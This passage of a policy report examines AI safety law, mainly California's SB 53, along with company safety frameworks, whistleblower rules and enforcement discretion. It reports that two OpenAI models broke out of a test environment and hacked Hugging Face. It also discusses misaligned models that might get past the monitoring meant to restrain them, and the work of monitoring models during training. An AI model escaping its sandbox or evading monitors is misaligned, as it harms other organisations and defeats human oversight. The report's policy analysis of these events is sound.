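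Congress remained deadlocked in August. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027, so any law overriding the states will need Democratic support and either Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto. New York has continued to prepare. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law, and the new office has opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

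Threatened federal action can affect state laws even if it never succeeds. The threat gives companies a reason to delay spending on compliance and legislators a reason to copy a law that the federal government has so far tolerated. Dayen feared that Hochul's rewrite might leave the industry with no need for federal preemption, because the states would have weakened their laws themselves.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

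A company can also push for a law to be strengthened. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Two of its models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without triggering any disclosure duty.

OpenAI wanted California's AI law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

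Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in controlling AI systems, thought that such rules could create a "moat" around established firms, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. Monitoring takes staff, technology and computing power, and smaller developers have less of each. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out that OpenAI had made much the same argument in 2025, when it wrote to Governor Newsom that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the costs of compliance.

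The strength of the charge depends on which developers the new duties would cover. If they applied only to large frontier developers, start-ups earning less than $500 million would be exempt, and the burden would fall on OpenAI's bigger rivals. If they applied to every frontier developer, Kimura's worry would be much stronger. Either way, OpenAI would have a head start because it has already done what it called "substantial engineering work" on its own safeguards. That advantage is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it doesn't make monitoring less useful, because a model that can break into another company's systems during a test is dangerous even if its developer never releases it.

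Nathan Calvin, who had tracked OpenAI's dealings over the bill, found the company's account of having supported SB 53 "a little funny", but welcomed the specific request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers.

The request reached the Legislature ten days before its session ended on 31 August, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the amendments passed in time. The company didn't say whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendments failed.

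## How do lawyers and staff inside a company decide what a rule requires?

The first people to interpret a new safety law usually work for the companies it regulates. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that their reading can become the law's accepted meaning, even in court. She called this "legal endogeneity", because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it regulates. Her main example was American employment law. Employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 with anti-discrimination policies, training and complaint procedures, but fifty years later workplaces were still markedly unequal by race and sex.

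### From a vague duty to proof of compliance

The legal scholar Ari Waldman sets out the stages of Edelman's theory in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). It starts with a vague duty. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination but neither defines it nor tells employers how to prevent it. Human resources managers and company lawyers had to work out what the law required, and they tended to see their task as protecting the employer from lawsuits. They wrote policies, created diversity offices, ran training and kept detailed records. They shared these methods with colleagues at other companies, and a standard set spread.

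An employee who suffered discrimination typically complained to a diversity officer before going to a lawyer or a judge, so the employer's own staff decided what the law meant in her case. If she sued anyway, the employer could cite its procedures in its defence.

Judges gradually came to accept that defence. At first they simply mentioned an employer's diversity office or complaints procedure. Later they treated it as evidence about whether discrimination had occurred, and in some cases they eventually accepted its mere existence as proof that none had. The Supreme Court encouraged them. In *Meritor* (1986) it suggested that a good enough complaints procedure could help protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment. In *Faragher* (1998) it created a formal defence for employers that took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee had unreasonably failed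 to use the employer's procedures.

Symbolic compliance means adopting the policies, offices and documents that a law suggests without changing the conduct that legislators wanted to change. (Matland's "symbolic" type of implementation is a different idea.) A written ban on discrimination can still be a first step towards changing a company's habits. But an employer can also leave the ban unenforced, give its diversity officer no power, or run a review board that rejects every claim, and it will look the same on paper as an employer that takes the law seriously.

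*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff lacked clout, and when the claim required them to rule on something about the organisation that they couldn't observe. A 2015 follow-up, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these structures uncritically.

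The judges' deference may not have decided the cases. A judge who already thought a claim was weak might have cited the employer's policy as one more reason to reject it. The sample also leaves out disputes that ended without a judicial opinion, including many settlements. Still, the rise in deference over 35 years is what Edelman's theory predicts.

In employment law, company procedures took decades to become a legal test. California's SB 53 starts much closer to that point because it already holds each company to its own safety framework. Unobservable conduct is a problem here too, since a judge can more easily see that a committee met and signed a form than whether its members took a risk assessment seriously. The finding about clout is more reassuring, since the plaintiff in an SB 53 case would be the State of California rather than a dismissed worker.

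Courts might defer to a company's internal procedures when applying SB 53's exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that had misdescribed its safety work might offer its review committee and records as evidence of good faith. The court would then have to examine how the committee actually worked, which the judges in Edelman's sample increasingly failed to do.

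### Two pictures of the privacy office

Privacy law is a closer comparison for frontier AI than employment law, because it applies to technology companies whose products change quickly and leaves them to work out much of the detail. Researchers who studied how these companies handle privacy law gave very different accounts.

Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), interviewed chief privacy officers, the executives responsible for how a company handles personal data. The researchers accepted that American privacy law looked weak and incomplete on paper, but found that leading companies did more than it required. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had become an active privacy regulator, and campaigners, journalists and customers added to the pressure. Privacy officers still used notices and consent forms,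 but they also tried to prevent uses of data that would violate customers' expectations. They regarded legal rules as a minimum, and some described themselves as stewards of other people's data.

The law's vagueness may have helped these officers. A company that can't be sure a completed form will satisfy the regulator needs someone who can judge what the regulator and the public will accept, and its executives have a reason to listen to that person. Bamberger and Mulligan later extended their research to Europe in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) and found that officers in the United States and Germany could innovate in ways that their counterparts in the other countries they studied could not.

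In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman examined whether the officers' ideas reached the products by interviewing engineers, programmers and lawyers at American technology companies and watching some of them develop products. Many of the engineers thought privacy meant giving users notice or just encrypting their data. Few remembered meeting one-to-one with a lawyer or privacy specialist to discuss their work. They often made privacy decisions as they went along and put speed and efficiency first. Because the engineers built the products, the products customers received reflected the engineers' view of privacy.

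The 2020 study looked at compliance more broadly, including the firms that sell compliance software. Waldman found that companies were using training sessions, audits and paper trails in place of privacy protection. Clearer rules didn't necessarily help, because many required a process, such as keeping records, and software could produce the records. Waldman later told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that technology companies were "really good at neutering process into check-box compliance".

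Part of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers interviewed. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers whose peers had named them as leaders in the field, nine of them by Waldman's count. These officers probably have more influence than the average privacy officer, and they have some reason to overstate it. Waldman's sample isn't representative either, since many interviewees were found through earlier ones and others through engineering conferences and mailing lists. People who sell record-keeping software also tend to emphasize records.

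The studies also came from different periods. Bamberger and Mulligan published their first results in 2011, as the FTC was establishing itself in the field. Waldman's research ran from about 2016 to 2019, while companies were preparing for and then applying the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation requires impact assessments and extensive records, so it created a market for tools to produce them.

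The two studies probably differ most in their setting. One describes executives and the other mostly describes the people below them, so both could be true of the same company. A chief privacy officer can have influence with the chief executive while a lower-level engineer has never met anyone from the privacy team.

In Edelman's account, vague duties let companies weaken the law in practice, while in Bamberger and Mulligan's they gave conscientious officers room to do more than the law required. Waldman found that companies that had experienced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into their products, which helps to reconcile the two accounts. Vague duties leave decisions to whoever has power inside the company, and an active regulator can shift power towards the people who want to take the duty seriously. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the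 companies that regulators pursued may have differed from the rest in size, resources or past scandals. Neither side measured harm to consumers, so their research can't settle which approach protects people better.

SB 53 has some of both weaknesses, because a company could treat its publication duties as mere paperwork and can choose its own assessment methods. On this reading, a safety officer's influence will depend a good deal on whether colleagues expect the Attorney General to ask questions.

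### What researchers know about AI staff

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Over those years, staff became more aware of these concerns, companies turned the work into regular jobs and routines, and more teams used toolkits and guidelines. But many practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often didn't fit their products or the way they worked.

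Most of this evidence is what people told researchers. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work and question them about it, and two ran controlled experiments. Employees may describe a process as their company designed it, or as they would like an outsider to see it.

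Very little of the research took place inside frontier labs. The review covers AI work across industry, and its search ended a month before California enacted SB 53, so none of the studies it covers could show how a frontier developer's staff apply that law. The most relevant workplaces are also among the hardest for researchers to get into, because companies guard their development methods from competitors.

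Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, avoided the problem of access by studying a company from within. Simon Jarvers was the AI governance officer of the company, a start-up that makes software to train and support industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related roles. From the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, he extracted 14 requirements that developers could act on, covering matters such as documentation, data, risk management and human oversight. At a workshop, the developers compared each requirement with what they already did, proposed ways to meet it, and ranked the proposals by impact and effort. The researchers surveyed them before and after, and then followed the work of putting three of the requirements into practice.

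Some requirements matched improvements the developers already wanted to make, others described things they were already doing, and the rest struck them as administrative overhead. They prioritized requirements that would help users or make their own work easier, and saw those that mainly served verification as box-ticking.

Conditions at the company favoured compliance. It had chosen to prepare for rules that didn't yet apply to its products, and one of the researchers was responsible for the programme under study, though an outside researcher helped to run the workshop and an academic supervisor reviewed the methods. If developers there saw verification as a chore, staff under pressure to release a frontier model seem unlikely to be more willing to do it.

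That matters for SB 53, which depends heavily on verification. A tester might willingly log a model's failures because the log helps to fix them, yet treat the quarterly summary for Cal OES as a form to complete. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest explaining to staff how each requirement improves the system or protects its users. Cal OES could help by asking informed questions about the summaries, so that the people who write them know someone reads them.

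### What gives safety staff leverage

Safety staff have the most direct influence when a release needs their consent. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it does not require anyone on the safety team to have a veto. A company could truthfully describe a process that lets its head of safety stop a release, or one that only asks for a memo the chief executive can ignore. However, a company that writes a veto into its framework and then overrides it has broken the law, so safety staff have good reason to care how the framework is worded.

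Access to the board gives employees a way around a manager who won't listen. SB 53's whistleblower clause, which FindLaw reproduces in full, requires a large developer to provide a channel through which certain employees can anonymously report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. The company must update the person who reported every month, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. This would make it harder for directors to claim later that they hadn't been told.

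Staff lose leverage when speaking up threatens their job or savings. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led its Ethical AI team, after she protested against the dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 about an agreement not to criticise the company. He said that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and that anyone who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed (San Francisco Public Press, 2025). A company can also weaken its safety staff by reorganising them, without punishing anyone. OpenAI disbanded Saunders's former team, Superalignment.

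### Whom does SB 53 protect?

The whistleblower clause bans retaliation against a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains how the two laws fit together.

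| Person making the report | Reports a catastrophic danger, but no violation of law | Reports a violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Not protected | Protected under the general law |
| Contractor, including an outside tester | Not protected | Not protected |

The lawyers who write a company's framework also influence what most of their colleagues can disclose without risking their jobs. Suppose an engineer outside the safety team discovers that a model gives expert help with making a pathogen, although the company has done everything its framework promised. California law may not protect the engineer for telling the Attorney General. If the company had promised to test for that ability and skipped the test, the engineer could safely report the omission. A vague framework therefore gives employees fewer violations to report,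 and it makes violations harder to prove.

The definition of a covered employee is unclear. LawAI notes that it could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then a cautious employee would probably assume the narrow reading.

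An employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly strong legal position. Once the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and can make the company pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, and the act offers whistleblowers no financial reward, unlike the laws in some other fields.

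The act also bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, so an agreement like the one Saunders described could not lawfully stop them from going to the Attorney General. The act doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the press. It also doesn't mention equity, so a court might have to decide whether taking away an employee's shares counts as retaliation.

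An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and not be covered by the anti-retaliation clause. The act doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to identify who made a report, and guessing may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel.

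### The September amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected many more people. According to the San Francisco Public Press, any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could have qualified until legislators rewrote the clause between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Governor Newsom's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) are often the outsiders who know most about a model's dangers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that removing contractors from the clause left both groups unprotected, and listed the removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

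Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said AI companies had worried about insiders revealing proprietary information. He argued that if too many people qualified for whistleblower protections, more of them might use the protections unfairly. Three trade associations had objected to any whistleblower law written for a single industry. They argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky, and that existing law was clearer because it protected reports of illegal acts.

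The trade associations' concern about clarity was reasonable, but it applies equally to safety staff and contractors. The worry about trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors, because the clause protects disclosures to the authorities and within the company, not to competitors or the public. SB 53 also exempts whistleblowers' reports to the Attorney General from California's public records law. Legislators could have covered outside testers on the same terms without giving them a right to publish what they knew.

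Any employee can report a violation of SB 53, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The Public Press went too far when it reported that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, the act protects people only when a safety problem has already caused injury or death. A covered employee who warns of a catastrophe needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real, not proof that the catastrophe will happen.

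The threshold for a catastrophe is still very high. Expecting a model to contribute to 40 deaths and less than $1 billion in damage would not meet it. According to LawAI, New York's existing labour law protects contractors as well as employees, and covers significant danger to even one person. This supports the view of Assembly Member Bores's office that the RAISE Act does not need most of its whistleblower provisions.

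From January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly anonymised summary of reports from covered employees. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, since it could mean that companies are behaving well, that staff are resolving problems internally, or that people who know about problems are afraid to report them.

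## What becomes of safety commitments that companies write themselves?

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework and therefore California law. The dispute concerned one row of a table that OpenAI had written ten months earlier, when nobody could fine the company for violating it.

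### One row of a table

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, the framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards "against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. If staff widely used a misaligned model that was also good at hacking, it might get past the monitoring meant to restrain it.

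A separate column describes the risks, and its sentence on this danger begins, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of steps, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally and concluded that a High model required misalignment safeguards, which OpenAI didn't appear to have. OpenAI replied that the two columns should be read together, so the safeguards are needed only if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to make its meaning more explicit. A spokesperson nevertheless said the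 company was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Other parts of the framework support each side. Staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying how a harm could plausibly happen, which helps OpenAI because a model without autonomy doesn't need a safeguard against a harm that requires it. But the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make when it argues that it has protected against a misaligned model. On that reading, OpenAI would have to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report, which its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews, and could not use it as a reason to skip the report. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would not be adequate for such a report.

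A separate row for long-range autonomy already calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any tracked category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity clause adds little. The Midas Project seems to have the stronger textual argument, though OpenAI's reading isn't absurd. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was less generous to OpenAI, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

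### Did the model lack autonomy?

OpenAI's reading helps only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust test for that. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench and on its own experts' judgement.

The other results in the system card are mixed. The model succeeded in 80% of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

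OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule that out. It had no definitive evidence about autonomy either, but in that case it didn't apply the safeguards. The two capabilities also overlap, since OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from end to end, which is close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the wording of the table wouldn't have mattered.

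### What SB 53 forbids here

SB 53 doesn't require misalignment safeguards or prohibit the release of a model that is good at hacking. OpenAI could have violated it either by failing to comply with its own framework or by making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.

The act's good-faith exception, as printed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, applies only to statements. If OpenAI sincerely misread its own framework, it might be excused for saying it had complied but still be liable for not complying.

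A court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 gives no rule for interpreting a company's document. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state. But they are also often wary of penalising someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. If they gave weight to the company's internal review, as Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity predicts, that would favour OpenAI too.

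No court has had to decide the question. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No case over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026.

California did sue OpenAI that November, after the company's models had hacked Hugging Face. The state had announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It also calls the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps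 News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim about harm to the community, which a state can bring even if the defendant never promised anything. The suit shows that California is willing to take a frontier developer to court, but it shouldn't be counted as enforcement of the promise in dispute in February.

The advocacy group ARI warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Much of the evidence against OpenAI in February came from the company itself, which had disclosed the High rating, the weak autonomy tests and the limits of its monitoring. A company that published a vaguer report would have been harder to accuse.

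### Reinterpreting, revising, not delivering

In February OpenAI kept the wording of its safety commitment but announced a new interpretation of it. A company can also change the wording openly, or keep it and not comply. SB 53 allows open changes if the company publishes a justification, and it penalises non-compliance, but it has no rule for reinterpretation. Acting on a new interpretation is therefore a violation only if a court rejects that interpretation, in which case it counts as ordinary non-compliance.

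This gives a company some reason to prefer reinterpretation, since it doesn't have to defend a change it says it hasn't made. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before releasing the model. That would have taken little effort, and outsiders could have asked, before OpenAI used the exemption, why a model without proven autonomy should be exempt.

In September, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim should be easier to settle than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for a published assessment. A court might still have to decide how much a company must publish for it to count as an assessment.

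### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known open revision on 24 February 2026. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had tied capability levels to required safeguards, and the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

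Anthropic still firmly promises to maintain its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use. A new "roadmap" sets safety goals that are "not hard commitments". Anthropic now lists security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model only as a recommendation for the industry.

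Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Outsiders would find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken either promise, because both depend on what the company believes about its rivals.

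Anthropic's main reason was that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It wrote that it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

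Another argument was that the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found this and the worry about competitors largely persuasive. Their first reaction had been "rather negative", but they became more positive after studying the details. They noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard, and that a footnote in the second version had already let it relax its standards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections.

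They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a credible warning. Publishing a Risk Report in which Anthropic concludes that the danger is too high but goes ahead anyway won't have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and argued that if only collective action will work, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

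Other critics were angrier. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The footnote partly answers them, but Williams and Freund found that the company had given the impression that the pause was binding and had failed to correct that impression.

The revision's Risk Reports serve the policy's aim, since they tell the public more about models used inside the company. Dropping the commitment to pause doesn't, unless Anthropic is right that pausing alone would make things worse. That could well be true, but almost any company in a race would conclude the same. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The promise was supposed to hold even when keeping it became difficult, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected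 that to happen. People who relied on the promise lost it, though Anthropic gave them some notice and an honest explanation.

### Scoring the promises

Several groups have tried to check companies' promises systematically. The first promises they checked were the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights.

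A company that disclosed nothing that earned a point would score zero there even if it protected its weights. The same method could overrate a company that describes its precautions well but neglects them.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By March 2026, 12 companies, including Anthropic, had adopted one, by Williams and Freund's count, so at least eight of the 20 hadn't. Publication is the easiest part of the promise to check, but it is little evidence of quality. When Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) at the French nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, the scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

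*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or discourages, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The framework's decision procedure helps explain that conclusion, because the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership can reject them.

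The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading companies twice a year, found in its 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This is useful evidence of a trend in what companies promise. None of these assessments had access to what happened inside the companies, so none could establish how often companies keep a promise when it is inconvenient. A company could deserve a low grade for making modest commitments even if it kept all of them.

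### Chemical plants

Researchers had better data on the chemical industry, because American factories must report their toxic emissions. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies. Members tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and after joining they improved no faster than nonmembers and, if anything, more slowly.

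King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the emissions data didn't capture, so the programme itself may not have slowed their improvement. But the study doesn't support the hope that signing up is enough, which is a bad sign for the White House Accord.

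SB 53 does have sanctions. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), helps answer whether they are the right kind. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment, and less likely if they had poor compliance records.

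California has this nearly backwards, because it threatens penalties but gives nobody the job of routinely inspecting frontier developers. The comparison with pollution inspection is loose, since an inspector can measure chimney emissions but nobody has an equally good instrument for misalignment. Still, the February dispute might have gone differently if an official had had the right to ask OpenAI, before the release, how it had established that the model lacked autonomy.

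### Does enforcement make companies promise less?

If the state can fine a company for breaking a published promise, the company has a reason to publish fewer or vaguer promises. Since SB 53 took effect, two leading developers have made clear that the law's requirements belong in a separate document from their main safety policy.

Anthropic handles SB 53 in a Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary". OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026, three and a half months after the Midas Project's accusation, when it designated its new *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

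| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model that can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Security controls, misuse safeguards, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" mitigations |
| Model that can attack many hardened critical systems without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy unless remaining risk is acceptable |
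| Manipulation of the public | Left to other company policies | Included, with an "exploratory" approach |
| Loss of control | Several research categories | Three risk tiers, mostly "exploratory" |

The new document omits the clause that caused the trouble in February and the promise to halt development. OpenAI has replaced them with a general promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which it judges for itself. A prosecutor would find it much harder to prove a violation of that promise than of the old table.

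This fits the theory that enforceable promises shrink, but doesn't prove it. The new document also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's Code of Practice, and a company has ordinary reasons to want one text that uses the legal definitions. It also covers more kinds of risk than the old one. SB 53 still partly covers the Preparedness Framework, because it bans materially misleading statements in any document about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, although the good-faith exception would apply to those statements.

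Some of the weakening also began too early for SB 53 to have caused it. In April 2025, months before the law passed, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause were also mostly about competition. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate document, so fear of a fine for breaking that document is a poor explanation for weakening its voluntary framework.

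A promise outside the enforceable document can still affect what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for a halt. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Some work on Astra continued under tighter security. Whether that honoured the promise depends on whether the new controls met the Critical standard, which the framework had left undefined.

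OpenAI had just let its models hack another company, so it might have done all this without any framework. The evidence indicates that companies have been moving their specific promises out of the documents that California can most easily enforce, while competition has weakened some of those promises. The next revision of the Preparedness Framework will be a better test. OpenAI has said that revision will include the August safeguards, and it could show its confidence in them by also adding them to the Frontier Governance Framework.

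## How do regulators use their discretion?

SB 53 allows California's Attorney General to sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but doesn't require it. The European Commission can likewise choose whether to fine a provider or demand access to a model. Officials therefore decide how strictly to enforce each law. They have few staff for the job, and most of their information comes from the companies they supervise.

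### Rationing attention

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) explains how front-line workers such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers cope when they have more cases than time, know less about each case than the rules assume, and have goals that are often vague or conflicting. They can't do the job as written, so they ration their services. They let queues grow, ask for another form, or favour the cases most likely to turn out well, which Lipsky called "creaming". They also sort people into a few types and handle each type by routine. If a welfare office can interview 40 applicants a day and 60 turn up, how it chooses the 40 is a policy, even though no legislator voted for it.

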